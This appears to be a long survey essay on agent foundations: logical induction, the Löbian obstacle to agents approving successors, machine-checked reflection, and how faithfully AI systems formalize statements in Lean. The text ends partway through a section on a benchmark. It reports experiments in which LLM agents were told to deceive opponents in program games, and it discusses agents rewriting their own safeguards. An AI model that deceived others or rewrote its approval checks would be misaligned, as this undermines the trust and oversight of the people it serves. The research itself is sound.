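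The trader behind this result buys a share of φₙ when it costs less than, say, 90 cents, then waits for the proof before buying again. If the market underpriced such sentences forever, the trader would make at least 10 cents infinitely often. But the waits can be enormous. If the proof of φₙ arrives on day 2ⁿ, a share bought on day 10 pays on day 1,024, and one bought on day 1,024 pays on a day whose number has 309 digits. Every price in between could be badly wrong without this trader profiting. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader would profit sooner, but they give no useful bound on how soon.

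### What a formal version would have to fix

Searches found no Lean formalization of the logical induction criterion or the existence theorem. A formalization may exist in Coq or Isabelle, or as part of a larger library such as Berns's. The closest machine-checked work is the Lean library by Duclaux and colleagues, which concerns proof search.

A formalizer would first have to choose how to encode trading strategies. Syntax trees, the obvious choice in Lean, can grow too quickly. In the convergence proof, the formula for each day's holdings uses the previous day's holdings three times, so its tree would roughly triple in size every day, and no program could write it down in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by writing a list of equations that refer to one another, and they compare their strategies to arithmetic circuits, in which one part can feed several others. A formalizer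 who used trees could rearrange the algebra to prevent the growth for this trader, but would have to check every other trader for the same problem.

Running time is harder to formalize. A Lean function has no running time, so "polynomial in n" needs a definition of a machine and a proof that each trader in the paper runs fast enough on it. The paper usually deals with this in a sentence. Formal statements also tend to need explicit bounds. For example, some formal statements in the Lean code that AI agents wrote for *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) have explicit constants where the text uses O-notation.

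Someone who formalized only the existence theorem could miss an error in the definition of the class of traders. The fewer traders the definition admits, the easier that theorem is to prove, and if it admitted only traders that never trade, every market would be a logical inductor. The theorems about the properties of logical inductors get harder to prove as the class shrinks, because each requires a particular trader to belong to it. Proving both kinds of theorem from one definition would therefore be a good check on the definition.

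In Lean, one can prove with Brouwer's theorem that suitable prices exist and then use the axiom of choice to pick some. This would give a sequence of prices but no program that computes it, so it would not prove the 2016 theorem, which is that such a program exists. A faithful formalization also has to prove that the algorithm's search through exact rational prices succeeds.

The definition of a plausible world is also easy to get wrong. The worlds plausible on day n must be those consistent with Dₙ, rather than with everything the deductive process will ever produce, because Budgeter has to calculate a trader's worst case on day n and can do so only from Dₙ.

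### Good reasoning, eventually

The criterion is meant to describe good reasoning by someone with limited time to calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed the criterion to meet two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and then proved that versions of ten more follow. Because they did not design it to meet those ten, the proofs are real evidence for the definition. They conclude that the criterion captures part of good reasoning.

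One of the remaining five is impossible to meet. It requires a reasoner to become certain of a general law as the checked instances come to include every case, and no computable method can do this while also being coherent in the limit. The other four matter more for an agent that has to act. The algorithm is extremely slow, and nobody can direct it toward a question that a decision depends on. It also offers no guarantee about what would follow if a false statement were true. An agent comparing its options may need to know this, because it will take only one of the actions it considers. Finally, logical induction explains only in a weak sense how a new theory gains support from old evidence.

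None of the ten properties includes a bound on how long it takes to hold. If two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is, so a logical inductor could price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for its first trillion days. In one of the paper's examples, a market on day 17 prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent. No program can calculate, for each theorem, how long its price will take to come within a given distance of $1, because such a program could be turned into a test for provability, which cannot exist.

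The paper's algorithm does have a bound, but a very weak one. TradingFirm gains at most $1, and the traders in it lose at most $2 between them, so trader k with budget b can win up to 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, that is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. If the market lost ten cents with every mistake this trader detects, the proof would allow more than 10³¹ mistakes. The order of the traders is arbitrary, so which patterns have the better bounds is also arbitrary.

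The criterion limits traders to polynomial time, but a logical inductor needs more time than any of them. Suppose a logical inductor could calculate its own prices in polynomial time. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". A trader could calculate that price, work out whether χₙ is true, and buy or sell accordingly, gaining at least 50 cents each time. By keeping only one bet open at a time, it would exploit the market, which the criterion rules out. So no logical inductor runs in polynomial time.

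Two reasoners can satisfy the criterion and still disagree forever about questions that have answers. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* constructs such a pair. The first is any logical inductor over PA, and its price for χₙ tends to 50 cents. The second uses traders with enough time to calculate the first one's prices. These include all the original traders, so the second is also a logical inductor. Its price for χₙ tends to $1 when χₙ is true and to zero when it is false.

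The average of the two is not a logical inductor. Its price for χₙ is close to 75 cents when χₙ is true and 25 cents when it is false, so a trader can buy in the first case, sell in the second, and gain about 25 cents each time. Averaging the opinions of two ideal reasoners can therefore produce opinions that fail the logical induction criterion, even though both reasoners satisfy it. By contrast, the average of two coherent probability distributions is always coherent.

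### Trust in one's own later prices

The self-trust theorem concerns what a logical inductor expects on day n, given what its price will be on some later day f(n). For an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ and a probability p, it states that

Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ] ≳ p · Eₙ[ Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ].

Here Eₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is a softened test of whether the later price exceeds p, and its value rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the price passes p. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. If the later price has a real chance of exceeding p, dividing both sides by the right-hand expectation shows that today's probability for φₙ, given that the later price will be above p, is roughly at least p. For example, an inductor that now gives φₙ a 20% chance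 would give it about 95% or more on the condition that the future price of φₙ will be above 95 cents.

The test has to be soft because some sentences are about their own later prices. Let φₙ be the sentence that φₙ's price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents. If that price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so under a sharp test the inductor should answer 0%, far below p. Under the soft test it answers roughly 50%. The theorem thus allows an inductor to distrust a later price when that price makes the sentence false.

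This trust differs from the kind Löb's theorem rules out because the inductor doesn't prove that it is reliable. It expects its later prices to be accurate on average, for sequences that a program can write out efficiently, with an error that vanishes in the limit. Those prices come from the same procedure and deductive process, so the self-trust theorem doesn't cover another agent's opinions. It also doesn't cover actions, so it doesn't settle whether an agent should hand control to a successor.

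A logical inductor treats consistency in a similar way. For any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols tends to 1 as n grows. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as trust that the deductive process will remain consistent for any specified period, however long. But the probability it assigns to the general statement "PA is consistent" does not tend to 1, since PA can't prove that statement.

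### The limit that fails the test

A logical inductor's prices converge to a final probability for every sentence. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that these final probabilities fail the criterion, even though they are coherent and give every theorem probability 1.

Suppose the theory leaves an infinite string of bits undecided. For each possible beginning of the string, there is a sentence saying that the string starts that way. A trader can buy one share of the sentence for the cheaper first bit, then one share of the sentence that extends this beginning by the cheaper next bit, and so on. The price at least halves at every step, so the shares cost at most $1 in total. In a world where the string matches all of these choices, every share pays $1. Because the prices never change, the trader has unlimited time to find the cheap sentences.

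The final probabilities are not computable, so they could not be a market's prices. The oddity remains, though, because the definition of exploitation applies to any sequence of prices. A better defense is that the trader profits only in a world that the deductive process will never confirm. The definition includes such profits by design, because without them a logical inductor could give an undecidable sentence probability zero, which most people want to rule out.

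Unpublished work examines a relaxed criterion that accepts constant prices. Reportedly, any method that meets the relaxed criterion for every deductive process also meets the original. If so, the problem affects only prices tailored to a single deductive process, which depend more on foreknowledge than on learning. This reply is promising but remains tentative until the proof is published.

*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* supports the criterion. The 2016 paper showed that one can build a logical inductor by simulating a market, and the post shows that every logical inductor has the same prices as some market in which all the polynomial-time traders take part. The proof adds one more trader, M, which always takes the other side, so if the rest buy three shares, M sells three. M can do this forever on a finite budget because the others cannot exploit the prices. According to a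 comment on the post, such a market differs from the 2016 paper's, where nobody takes the other side of TradingFirm's orders.

The post compares this to showing that any agent with certain sensible preferences acts as if it maximized expected utility. The comparison is fair, but the theorem reveals little about how an inductor reasons. M has no strategy of its own, since its orders are defined as whatever balances the market at prices already given. A reasoner that reached its prices in an entirely different way would have the same representation.

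### A descriptive use of the criterion

One research agenda from 2026 uses logical induction to describe agents rather than to set a standard for them. Suppose a machine moves its arm whenever a predictor inside it predicts that the arm will move. The predictor will learn that such predictions come true when it makes them. The agenda treats these predictions as the agent's actions. A goal is then a statement that depends on those actions and to which the predictor assigns a high probability. The order in which TradingFirm lists its traders models inductive bias, and perhaps an agent's preferences or character.

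For this purpose it helps that many different inductors satisfy the criterion, because equally capable agents can differ in character. But the order of the traders matters mainly before prices settle and on questions that the deductive process never answers, where the criterion imposes little. For example, an agent that acts on an inductor's prices may always take $5 over $10 because it believes that taking the $10 would turn out worse, and it never tests this belief. A different order of traders could lead it to take the $10. In such cases the explanation comes from the particular algorithm, and the criterion adds little.

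The agenda's author also considers the criterion far too strong for a bounded mind. A sensible person gives even odds on a distant binary digit of π until there is time to calculate it, whereas a logical inductor has to get the nth digit right by about day n. The criterion requires this because a program can calculate that digit in time polynomial in n, and a trader could use the program to profit from wrong prices. Even odds are still right for digits too distant to calculate, such as the 2ⁿth if there is no fast way to calculate it. But an inductor has to keep up with every polynomial-time calculation at once, and no known shortcut approximates that.

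As a remedy, the author proposes admitting only traders that are simple by some measure. More markets would then qualify, and some might be practical to compute. Someone would have to check which of the 2016 theorems still hold, since each depends on a particular trader that the new rule might exclude.

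## Agents that trust their successors, and whether real systems fit the definitions

A logical inductor expects its own later prices to be accurate, but an agent that builds a successor has to rely on what another agent will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 for agents that act only on proof. They wanted such an agent to "tile", meaning that it approves building an agent much like itself, which can approve another, and so on. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that introduced their paper, the most straightforward formal model runs into a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle.

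### Why an agent cannot approve its own copy

Let T be the theory in which the parent agent reasons, and let Safe(b) mean that action b either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. The parent takes an action b only when it proves Safe(b) in T. Suppose it considers building a successor that uses the same rule and theory.

1. By reading the successor's code, the parent proves in T that if the successor takes an action b, then □Safe(b).
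2. To approve the successor, the parent has to prove in T that if the successor takes b, then Safe(b).
3. The parent doesn't know which actions the successor will choose, so the natural way to get from line 1 to line 2 is to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every available action.
4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves Safe(b) for every one of those actions.

If one of the actions is erasing all the backups, T proves that erasing them is safe. A sound theory can't prove that, so it can't prove all the implications in line 3. The parent therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor that follows exactly the same rule as the parent.

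The obstacle affects only proofs that the parent hasn't seen. If the successor hands over a finished proof that b is safe, the parent can check it and accept the conclusion. Checking all of the successor's actions in advance would also avoid the obstacle, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ruled this out with what they called the Vingean principle, which requires the parent to approve the successor based on its general properties, without predicting its particular choices.

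### Ways round the obstacle, and what they cost

The parent can use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₁ be T plus every sentence of the form "if T proves φ, then φ", let T₂ add the same sentences about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve one that reasons in T₂, which can approve one that reasons in T₁. But each successor can prove less than its parent, which is the opposite of self-improvement, and the chain ends after finitely many generations. This is true even if the chain starts at an infinite level, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

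One could instead have each theory trust the next, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on without end. But if all the theories follow the same pattern, T₀ can prove that T₁ proves everything T₀ does. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it then trusts itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves everything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this by adding a condition: Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory. For any particular n, a calculation confirms the condition, so Tₙ can trust Tₙ₊₁. T₀ can't prove the condition for all n at once, which blocks the argument above. But T₀ does prove that the condition fails for some n, which means it proves that set theory is inconsistent. These agents can therefore keep building successors as strong as themselves, but they must accept a claim that almost all mathematicians think is false.

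Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other method, parametric polymorphism, adds a constant κ, a natural number whose value the axioms do not fix. Under a new axiom, if κ is above zero and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. When the successor proves an action safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The axiom is trivially true if κ is 0, and induction shows that κ can consistently have any larger value.

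The post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that κ does not eventually run out. The agent never discovers anything about κ and can always build another agent of the same kind. The drawback is that the parent's guarantee is always one step shorter than the successor's. It is also hard to say what κ stands for, since it doesn't measure anything in the agent's world.

A looser condition for action can sound cautious and still permit unsafe actions. Suppose an agent may take any acceptable action, where b is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. This definition implies that if T proves that b is acceptable, then b is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that b is acceptable, whatever b is. The agent may therefore take any action, including erasing the backups.

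Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a subtler problem with loosening the condition. An agent allowed to act on a proof of A, a proof that A is provable, a proof that this is provable, and so on might prove "A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. It then couldn't act, even though a proof of either half would have been enough. Weaver adds a predicate for what the agent may assert. A theory with this predicate can in effect verify its own soundness, but only if we don't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not.

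Another option is to change the logic of belief. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this. Löb's theorem follows from the three derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma, so a logic that keeps self-referring sentences must weaken at least one of the conditions to avoid the theorem. An agent might then not know some consequence of what it knows, or not know that it knows something.

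Certain proof-based agents tile if they can prove that their environment has a few specific properties. These agents are meliorizers, which start with a fallback plan and look for improvements on it instead of searching for the best possible plan. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that causal graphs with a particular structure are one such environment.

### The part that a computer has checked

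*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) carries out a version of this work in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). The paper starts from a formal copy of HOL inside HOL. For a given sentence φ, its software proves in the outer logic that if φ is provable in the inner logic, then φ is true.

This requires an extra assumption, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ordinary set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that it exists. They use it to build a model of the inner logic, in which every provable sentence is true, and show that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. The inner logic lacks the extra assumption, so the result justifies trust in only one generation of successors.

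To support more, they use a long sequence of such cardinals. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. Safe(t, v) means that version v, and any versions it leads to, behave safely for t updates. Let L(t) be the assumption that there are t nested cardinals of the right kind. The system installs v only if it receives a proof in the inner logic that, for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v). HOL4 checked the following principle:

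if the inner logic proves "for all t, L(t) → Safe(t, v)", then for all t, L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

The parent needs one more cardinal than its successor, but after an update there is one fewer update left. The two changes cancel, so the next version can use the same argument. This is the same method as κ, with cardinals in place of an unexplained number. The designers of the original system still have to assume L(t) for every t. If a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is a standard but much stronger assumption, then there is a model in which L(t) holds for every t.

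The machine-checked result is about reflection and doesn't include an operating system or an agent. `Safe` stands for any two-place predicate, and Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-modifying system to future work. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that writing the code exposed difficulties that weren't obvious from the theory, mainly with the way HOL lets one theorem cover many types at once. Their next goal was to build toy agents inside HOL.

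Fallenstein and Kumar also describe Milawa, a theorem prover that actually replaces itself. It accepts a new proof checker when given a proof that the old checker could have proved everything the new one accepts. This condition compares two kinds of provability and doesn't require "if provable, then true", so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the replacement. As a result, a new checker can be faster but can't prove anything the old one couldn't. Milawa does not itself establish that its theorems are true; its users have to trust the original checker.

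Another simple policy is to freeze the part of the system that approves replacements, so that its designers have to verify that part only once. One commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling research, prefers this approach. The commenter would accept a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm if the AI it produces can still become very powerful, and thinks this could make desirable properties easier to prove. This seems sensible if developers keep control of updates, but it doesn't help with an AI that can rewrite the frozen part.

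### Trust without proof

The obstacle depends on agents reasoning by proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They therefore study agents that maximize expected utility. They define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, the first would not prefer to modify the second. They present their theorems as mathematical sketches to be developed further.

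In Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem, an agent chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that only the agent's outward behavior affects its utility. Then for any policy that involves self-modification, there is an equally good one that produces the same outward behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in advance, in a single calculation, and has no later decisions to trust.

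An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets having done so, and then chooses again. It knows that it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks that its other choice is red with probability q, it expects 5q dollars from pressing red and 10(1 − q) dollars from pressing green. So it presses red whenever q is above two thirds, and may end up with $5 instead of $10, which gives it a good reason to rewrite itself.

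To rule out these cases, Demski and colleagues first assume that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good. They call this "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to assuming that the agent approves of its own decisions. They then try weaker assumptions. Under one, which they call faith in joint argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well by waiting to maximize when a later choice comes up as by fixing that choice now.

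A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, analyzes the case where this faith is slightly misplaced. An agent whose error is at most ε prefers self-modification by at most ε, so the error doesn't grow. The agent would stop wanting to modify itself only if the error shrank to zero as it learned, for all self-modifying actions together. Nobody has shown that a learning agent achieves this.

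There is a similar hope for reasoners that weigh arguments instead of accepting proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a "heuristic estimator", which revises its estimate of a quantity as it sees more arguments. The estimator trusts itself if it raises its estimate when it learns that a good argument for a large value exists, before seeing that argument. The paper makes the plausible conjecture that Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the estimator can withdraw a conclusion later.

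The definition of trust in *Understanding Trust* may not be adequate, since an agent might leave its successor alone because it doesn't care what the successor does. A harmful goal can also tile just as well as a good one. Demski and colleagues hope that tiling theorems will eventually help people decide when to trust an AI, but the present theorems concern only whether an agent would keep its properties, whatever those are.

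### A Lean library about self-improving agents

In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) asks when an agent that has learned from a teacher can safely do without one. In the main model, the teacher answers yes-or-no questions about a hidden rule, and everyone knows what kinds of rule are possible.

For example, suppose the rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and outputs 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. The hidden rule uses the last two digits. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses only the third digit from the end gives the same three answers but disagrees about the number 1. The answer for 6 added no information, because it follows from the answers for 3 and 5. Under Lu's protocol, the agent would have to ask about 1 instead of 6. Only one rule would then fit, and the agent would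 no longer need the teacher. The agent may rewrite the program that proposes questions, but not the part that checks whether a question is informative.

This guarantee depends on knowing in advance which questions are enough. Lu proves that no program can always find such a list from arbitrary candidate rules, even when there are only two. Suppose one rule always answers 0, and the other answers 1 at t if some chosen program has halted within t steps and 0 otherwise. A sufficient list must include a point where the rules differ, if there is one, so checking both rules on the list would show whether the program ever halts.

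In one setting of Lu's experiments, a method that used a simpler test, dismissing the teacher once its predictions stopped changing, left an error rate above 2% in 193 of 600 trials. A method with a list of sufficient questions found the exact rule every time and asked fewer than half as many questions.

The Lean files use only the three standard axioms and contain no unfinished proofs, but they cover only part of the paper:

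| Topic | What Lean checks | What remains unformalized |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with access to a resource | Some problems stay out of reach, in the library's own model of such programs | The match between that model and standard oracle machines |
| Self-revision | An ordinary program can simulate a system that rewrites itself | A classical lemma about answers that settle after finitely many changes |
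| Rules like the one above | Which answers the earlier ones determine, and the minimum number of questions | The full program that screens the agent's questions |
| A finite list of N rules | The learner stops, is correct and asks at most N − 1 questions | |
| The impossibility result | One step of the argument, for finite lists | The link to the halting problem |

Lu supplies a file that lists every formal statement in the paper and records which parts remain unchecked. A strict version of the build fails if anything is missing. This is good practice because readers don't have to discover for themselves that a successful build covers less than the paper.

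Lu's definition of a self-revising agent is extremely broad. It includes any program, together with everything the program stores and changes, whose next state is computable from its present state and its resources. The theorem about such agents is correspondingly weak. It shows that rewriting itself doesn't let an agent solve problems that no ordinary program with the same resources can solve. This applies to every digital AI system, but also to a pocket calculator, and Lu stresses that it sets no limit on practical improvement. The definition of tiling agents leads to much more specific conclusions, but few real systems come close to satisfying it.

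### How far a real system fits the definition

Yudkowsky gives a practical reason for requiring proof. If each self-modification had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that made 10,000 of them would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Proofs from true axioms don't accumulate risk this way. The argument is strongest for changes to code that runs on a chip, where events are almost deterministic. But if the axioms misdescribe the world, or if Safe leaves out something important, every proof can be wrong at once. Today's AI agents, mostly built on language models, don't wait for a proof before acting.

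Language models also do not reason in a fixed theory. Which arguments a model accepts depends on its training and its context. A model that writes Lean proofs works with a fixed set of axioms, but those axioms are part of Lean, and the model can also make claims that Lean never checks.

Access to the source code doesn't help as much as the definition implies. A developer can copy every number in a neural network and still be unable to prove much about what the network will do. Line 1 of the derivation above requires a proof that the successor acts only on proofs of safety. For a language model, the argument fails at that line, before Löb's theorem becomes relevant.

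The formal agent also has no uncertainty. New evidence can make a probable conclusion improbable, but it cannot invalidate a proof. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his post that first-order logic fits most real environments poorly and that the paper is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work".

Yudkowsky argues that research has to start with simple cases. He says that someone who can't explain how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power doesn't understand chess well enough to write a practical program. In the comments, one reader objects that there could be ten billion equally likely models of future AI, so work on any one of them will probably be irrelevant. The reader asks why this model is better than treating a self-improving AI like the Chinese economy, or like a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules. Yudkowsky replies that people can at least state exactly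 what a definite model can't do.

People agree on the rules of chess but not on the definition of an agent, which weakens the chess analogy. The reply to the objection is better supported when researchers have proved that a result still holds under a more realistic assumption. Critch did this for limits on proof length, and treats the failure of self-trust and the cooperation of FairBots as the same phenomenon. A theory T can prove self-trust for any one limit, but the bounded version of Löb's theorem blocks a general proof for all limits.

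Adding uncertainty, by contrast, removes the Löbian obstacle but gives the agent other problems, such as the two buttons. For successor trust, at least, the claim that more realistic versions behave like the simple ones is right about limited proof search but wrong about probability, so researchers have to check each relaxation separately.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Some direct evidence about real systems comes from games like those FairBot plays. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models understand programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They took 239 programs written by people and asked each model whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden, and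 84% with nearly every other name in the code scrambled as well. Asking a model to reason step by step helped a great deal, raising the score of one small model, Mistral Small, from 40% to 80%.

This shows that the models could follow ordinary code and did not merely recognize famous strategies by name. It doesn't test the reasoning in Löb's theorem, because the opponent was fixed and simple, so the models never had to predict a program whose behavior depended on a prediction about another program.

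In the main experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs. Each program received its opponent's source code as input and then played ten rounds. Afterward the agents saw the results and their opponent's code, and wrote new programs. Each run had ten such cycles, and each pairing had ten runs, for both the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximize their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

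The agents responded to each other's programs. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of the programs written after the first cycle as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. But when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how the opponent's code affected each program's decisions, they found that its influence was greatest in the first cycle and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs also became simpler, because the agents settled on variants of Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move.

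Tit-for-Tat works because the players meet repeatedly, and unlike FairBot, it doesn't need to read its opponent's source code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal verification, and nothing they report suggests that the programs cooperated through a self-referential proof. One deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated its opponent's reply before each move in the coin game, but the program assumed a greedy opponent and looked only one move ahead.

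Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also studied which kinds of agent would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the coin game, the pure score-maximizers took over, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma both the cooperative and the deceptive agents could form stable populations. The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only three sets of instructions, and a program equilibrium requires that no other program would do better.

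A single-round version of the game would test the theorem's mechanism better. Tit-for-Tat would have no earlier move to copy, so a program could cooperate selectively only by using its opponent's code. Researchers could then rewrite that code without changing what it does, to see whether the program was reasoning about behavior or just recognizing familiar text.

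## Checking a formal statement against its source: experiments and case reports

When a theorem about agents appears in Lean, someone has to compare the code with the paper it came from. Researchers have recently measured how well people and AI systems do this. Their results cover only whether the code is faithful to the source, not whether the source's definitions are good. Nearly all the evidence comes from university mathematics and small programs. The same kinds of mistake should occur in agent foundations, because they come from Lean's conventions and the imprecision of English. The error rates may differ, since Lean's main library, Mathlib, defines most of the objects in a mathematics textbook but has no definition of an agent or its successor.

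### How often code that compiles is unfaithful

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from four textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra into Lean. The systems had to state each theorem but didn't have to prove it. The researchers used no answer key, because a theorem can have several faithful translations. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

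To test this rule, three people graded 59 translations by another system, Aristotle, without seeing the judges' grades. The rule agreed with the majority in 54 cases, or 92%. The majority approved 44 of the 46 translations that the rule accepted. The rule also rejected seven translations that compiled, three of which the graders considered faithful.

| Translator | Compiled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
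| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 24% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and another model's drafts | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96% | 83% |

GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the last two rows.

With Lean's error messages, GPT-5.2 could keep repairing its code until it compiled. The number of accepted translations rose from 45 to 127, but the number that compiled and failed the faithfulness test rose from 9 to 76. For the version with all three tools, people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but failed the test, and a majority of reviewers judged 54 of them unfaithful. So at least 27% of the code that compiled did not state the textbook's theorem. With error messages available, the judges accepted 83% of the translations that took one or two steps and only 12% of those that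 took 19 to 24, though harder statements probably also need more steps.

One of the unfaithful translations was of a textbook claim that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib's inverse function returns the zero matrix for any matrix that has no inverse, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the Lean hypotheses but does not contain the identity. In another case, a condition on every loop in a region became a condition that does not involve the loop and always holds.

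Both mistakes make the theorem false, so anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck and might find the error. A proof attempt wouldn't reveal some of the other errors, such as tautologies, theorems whose conclusion was just `True`, and hypotheses that nothing satisfies.

*StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) describes similar problems in 100 statements written by AI models. Two Lean experts examined the statements, and the common errors they found included missing conditions and "if and only if" claims with only one direction. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) gives AI judges a checklist that includes the direction of implications, the order of quantifiers, and whether something merely possible has been stated as actual.

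Quantifier order is especially important in agent foundations. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem assumes that a single proof covers every search limit k. This is stronger than assuming that for every k there is a proof, though the two look much the same in English. The claims that FairBot's opponent "cooperates" and "provably cooperates" also differ, and FairBot's action depends only on the second.

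### Where human reviewers disagree

In the sample of 59, pairs of reviewers agreed 76% to 91% of the time. On 69 harder cases, all of which had compiled but failed GPT-5.2's test, pairs agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. The reviewers called most of these translations unfaithful, so they would often have agreed by chance, and their actual agreement was only modestly higher. Reviewers graded the statement about matrices 10, 5 and 2. The one who gave it a 10 may have read "inverse" as a mathematician normally would.

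Some disagreements were about what counts as stating a property. One translation concerned the function that sends x to (x, 1). It stated that the function is injective but not that it is a homomorphism, because the function's type in Mathlib already guarantees that. Both AI judges gave the translation a score of 10, but two of the three people rejected it.

A type can also add restrictions that a reader doesn't notice. In the Lean library by Duclaux and colleagues, "every opponent" covers only opponents written in one small language. This restriction comes from the type of programs, so it doesn't appear as a hypothesis in the theorem.

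Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, review translations that had been rejected, and then had GPT-6.1 Sol check the review. The models found two errors that most of the human reviewers had missed, and Lean confirmed both. One translation had dropped the hypothesis a ≤ b, without which the statement was false.

The source statement may itself be faulty. Of the 227 statements, 18 were false as written or had lost necessary context when they were extracted from the book. A faithful translation of a false statement is also false, and quietly repairing the statement makes the translation unfaithful. Duclaux and colleagues faced this problem with the mistaken footnote about DIMCID and reported their correction, so readers can see where the Lean theorem departs from its source.

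### Better translators produce more false alarms

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra translated far better than GPT-5.2 had, even without tools. GPT-5.2, as judge, rejected 54 of their translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and attributed only four to translator errors, 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and seven to either the judge or the textbook. GPT-5.2 had given two essentially identical translations grades of 10 and 2. Lean proved the two versions equivalent in nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

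We would expect this from a judge with constant error rates. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, about 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, about 8% of its rejections are correct, and a person checking them would spend most of the time on faithful translations.

The low error count calls for caution because nobody reviewed the newer models' accepted translations, so their overall error rate is unknown. Claude Opus 5.5 also took part in reviewing its own work, and in tests against human labels the review missed about one error in six. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training. Even so, newer models are clearly much better at translating textbook statements. It is harder to say whether they do equally well with a new paper about agents,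 which may use terms that Mathlib lacks.

### A benchmark with an unreliable answer key

CLEVER is a set of 161 short programming problems in Lean. For each one, an AI system reads an English description and writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. It then has to prove that its specification is equivalent to one written by a person. This looks stricter than asking a judge to grade the specification, because Lean checks the proof.

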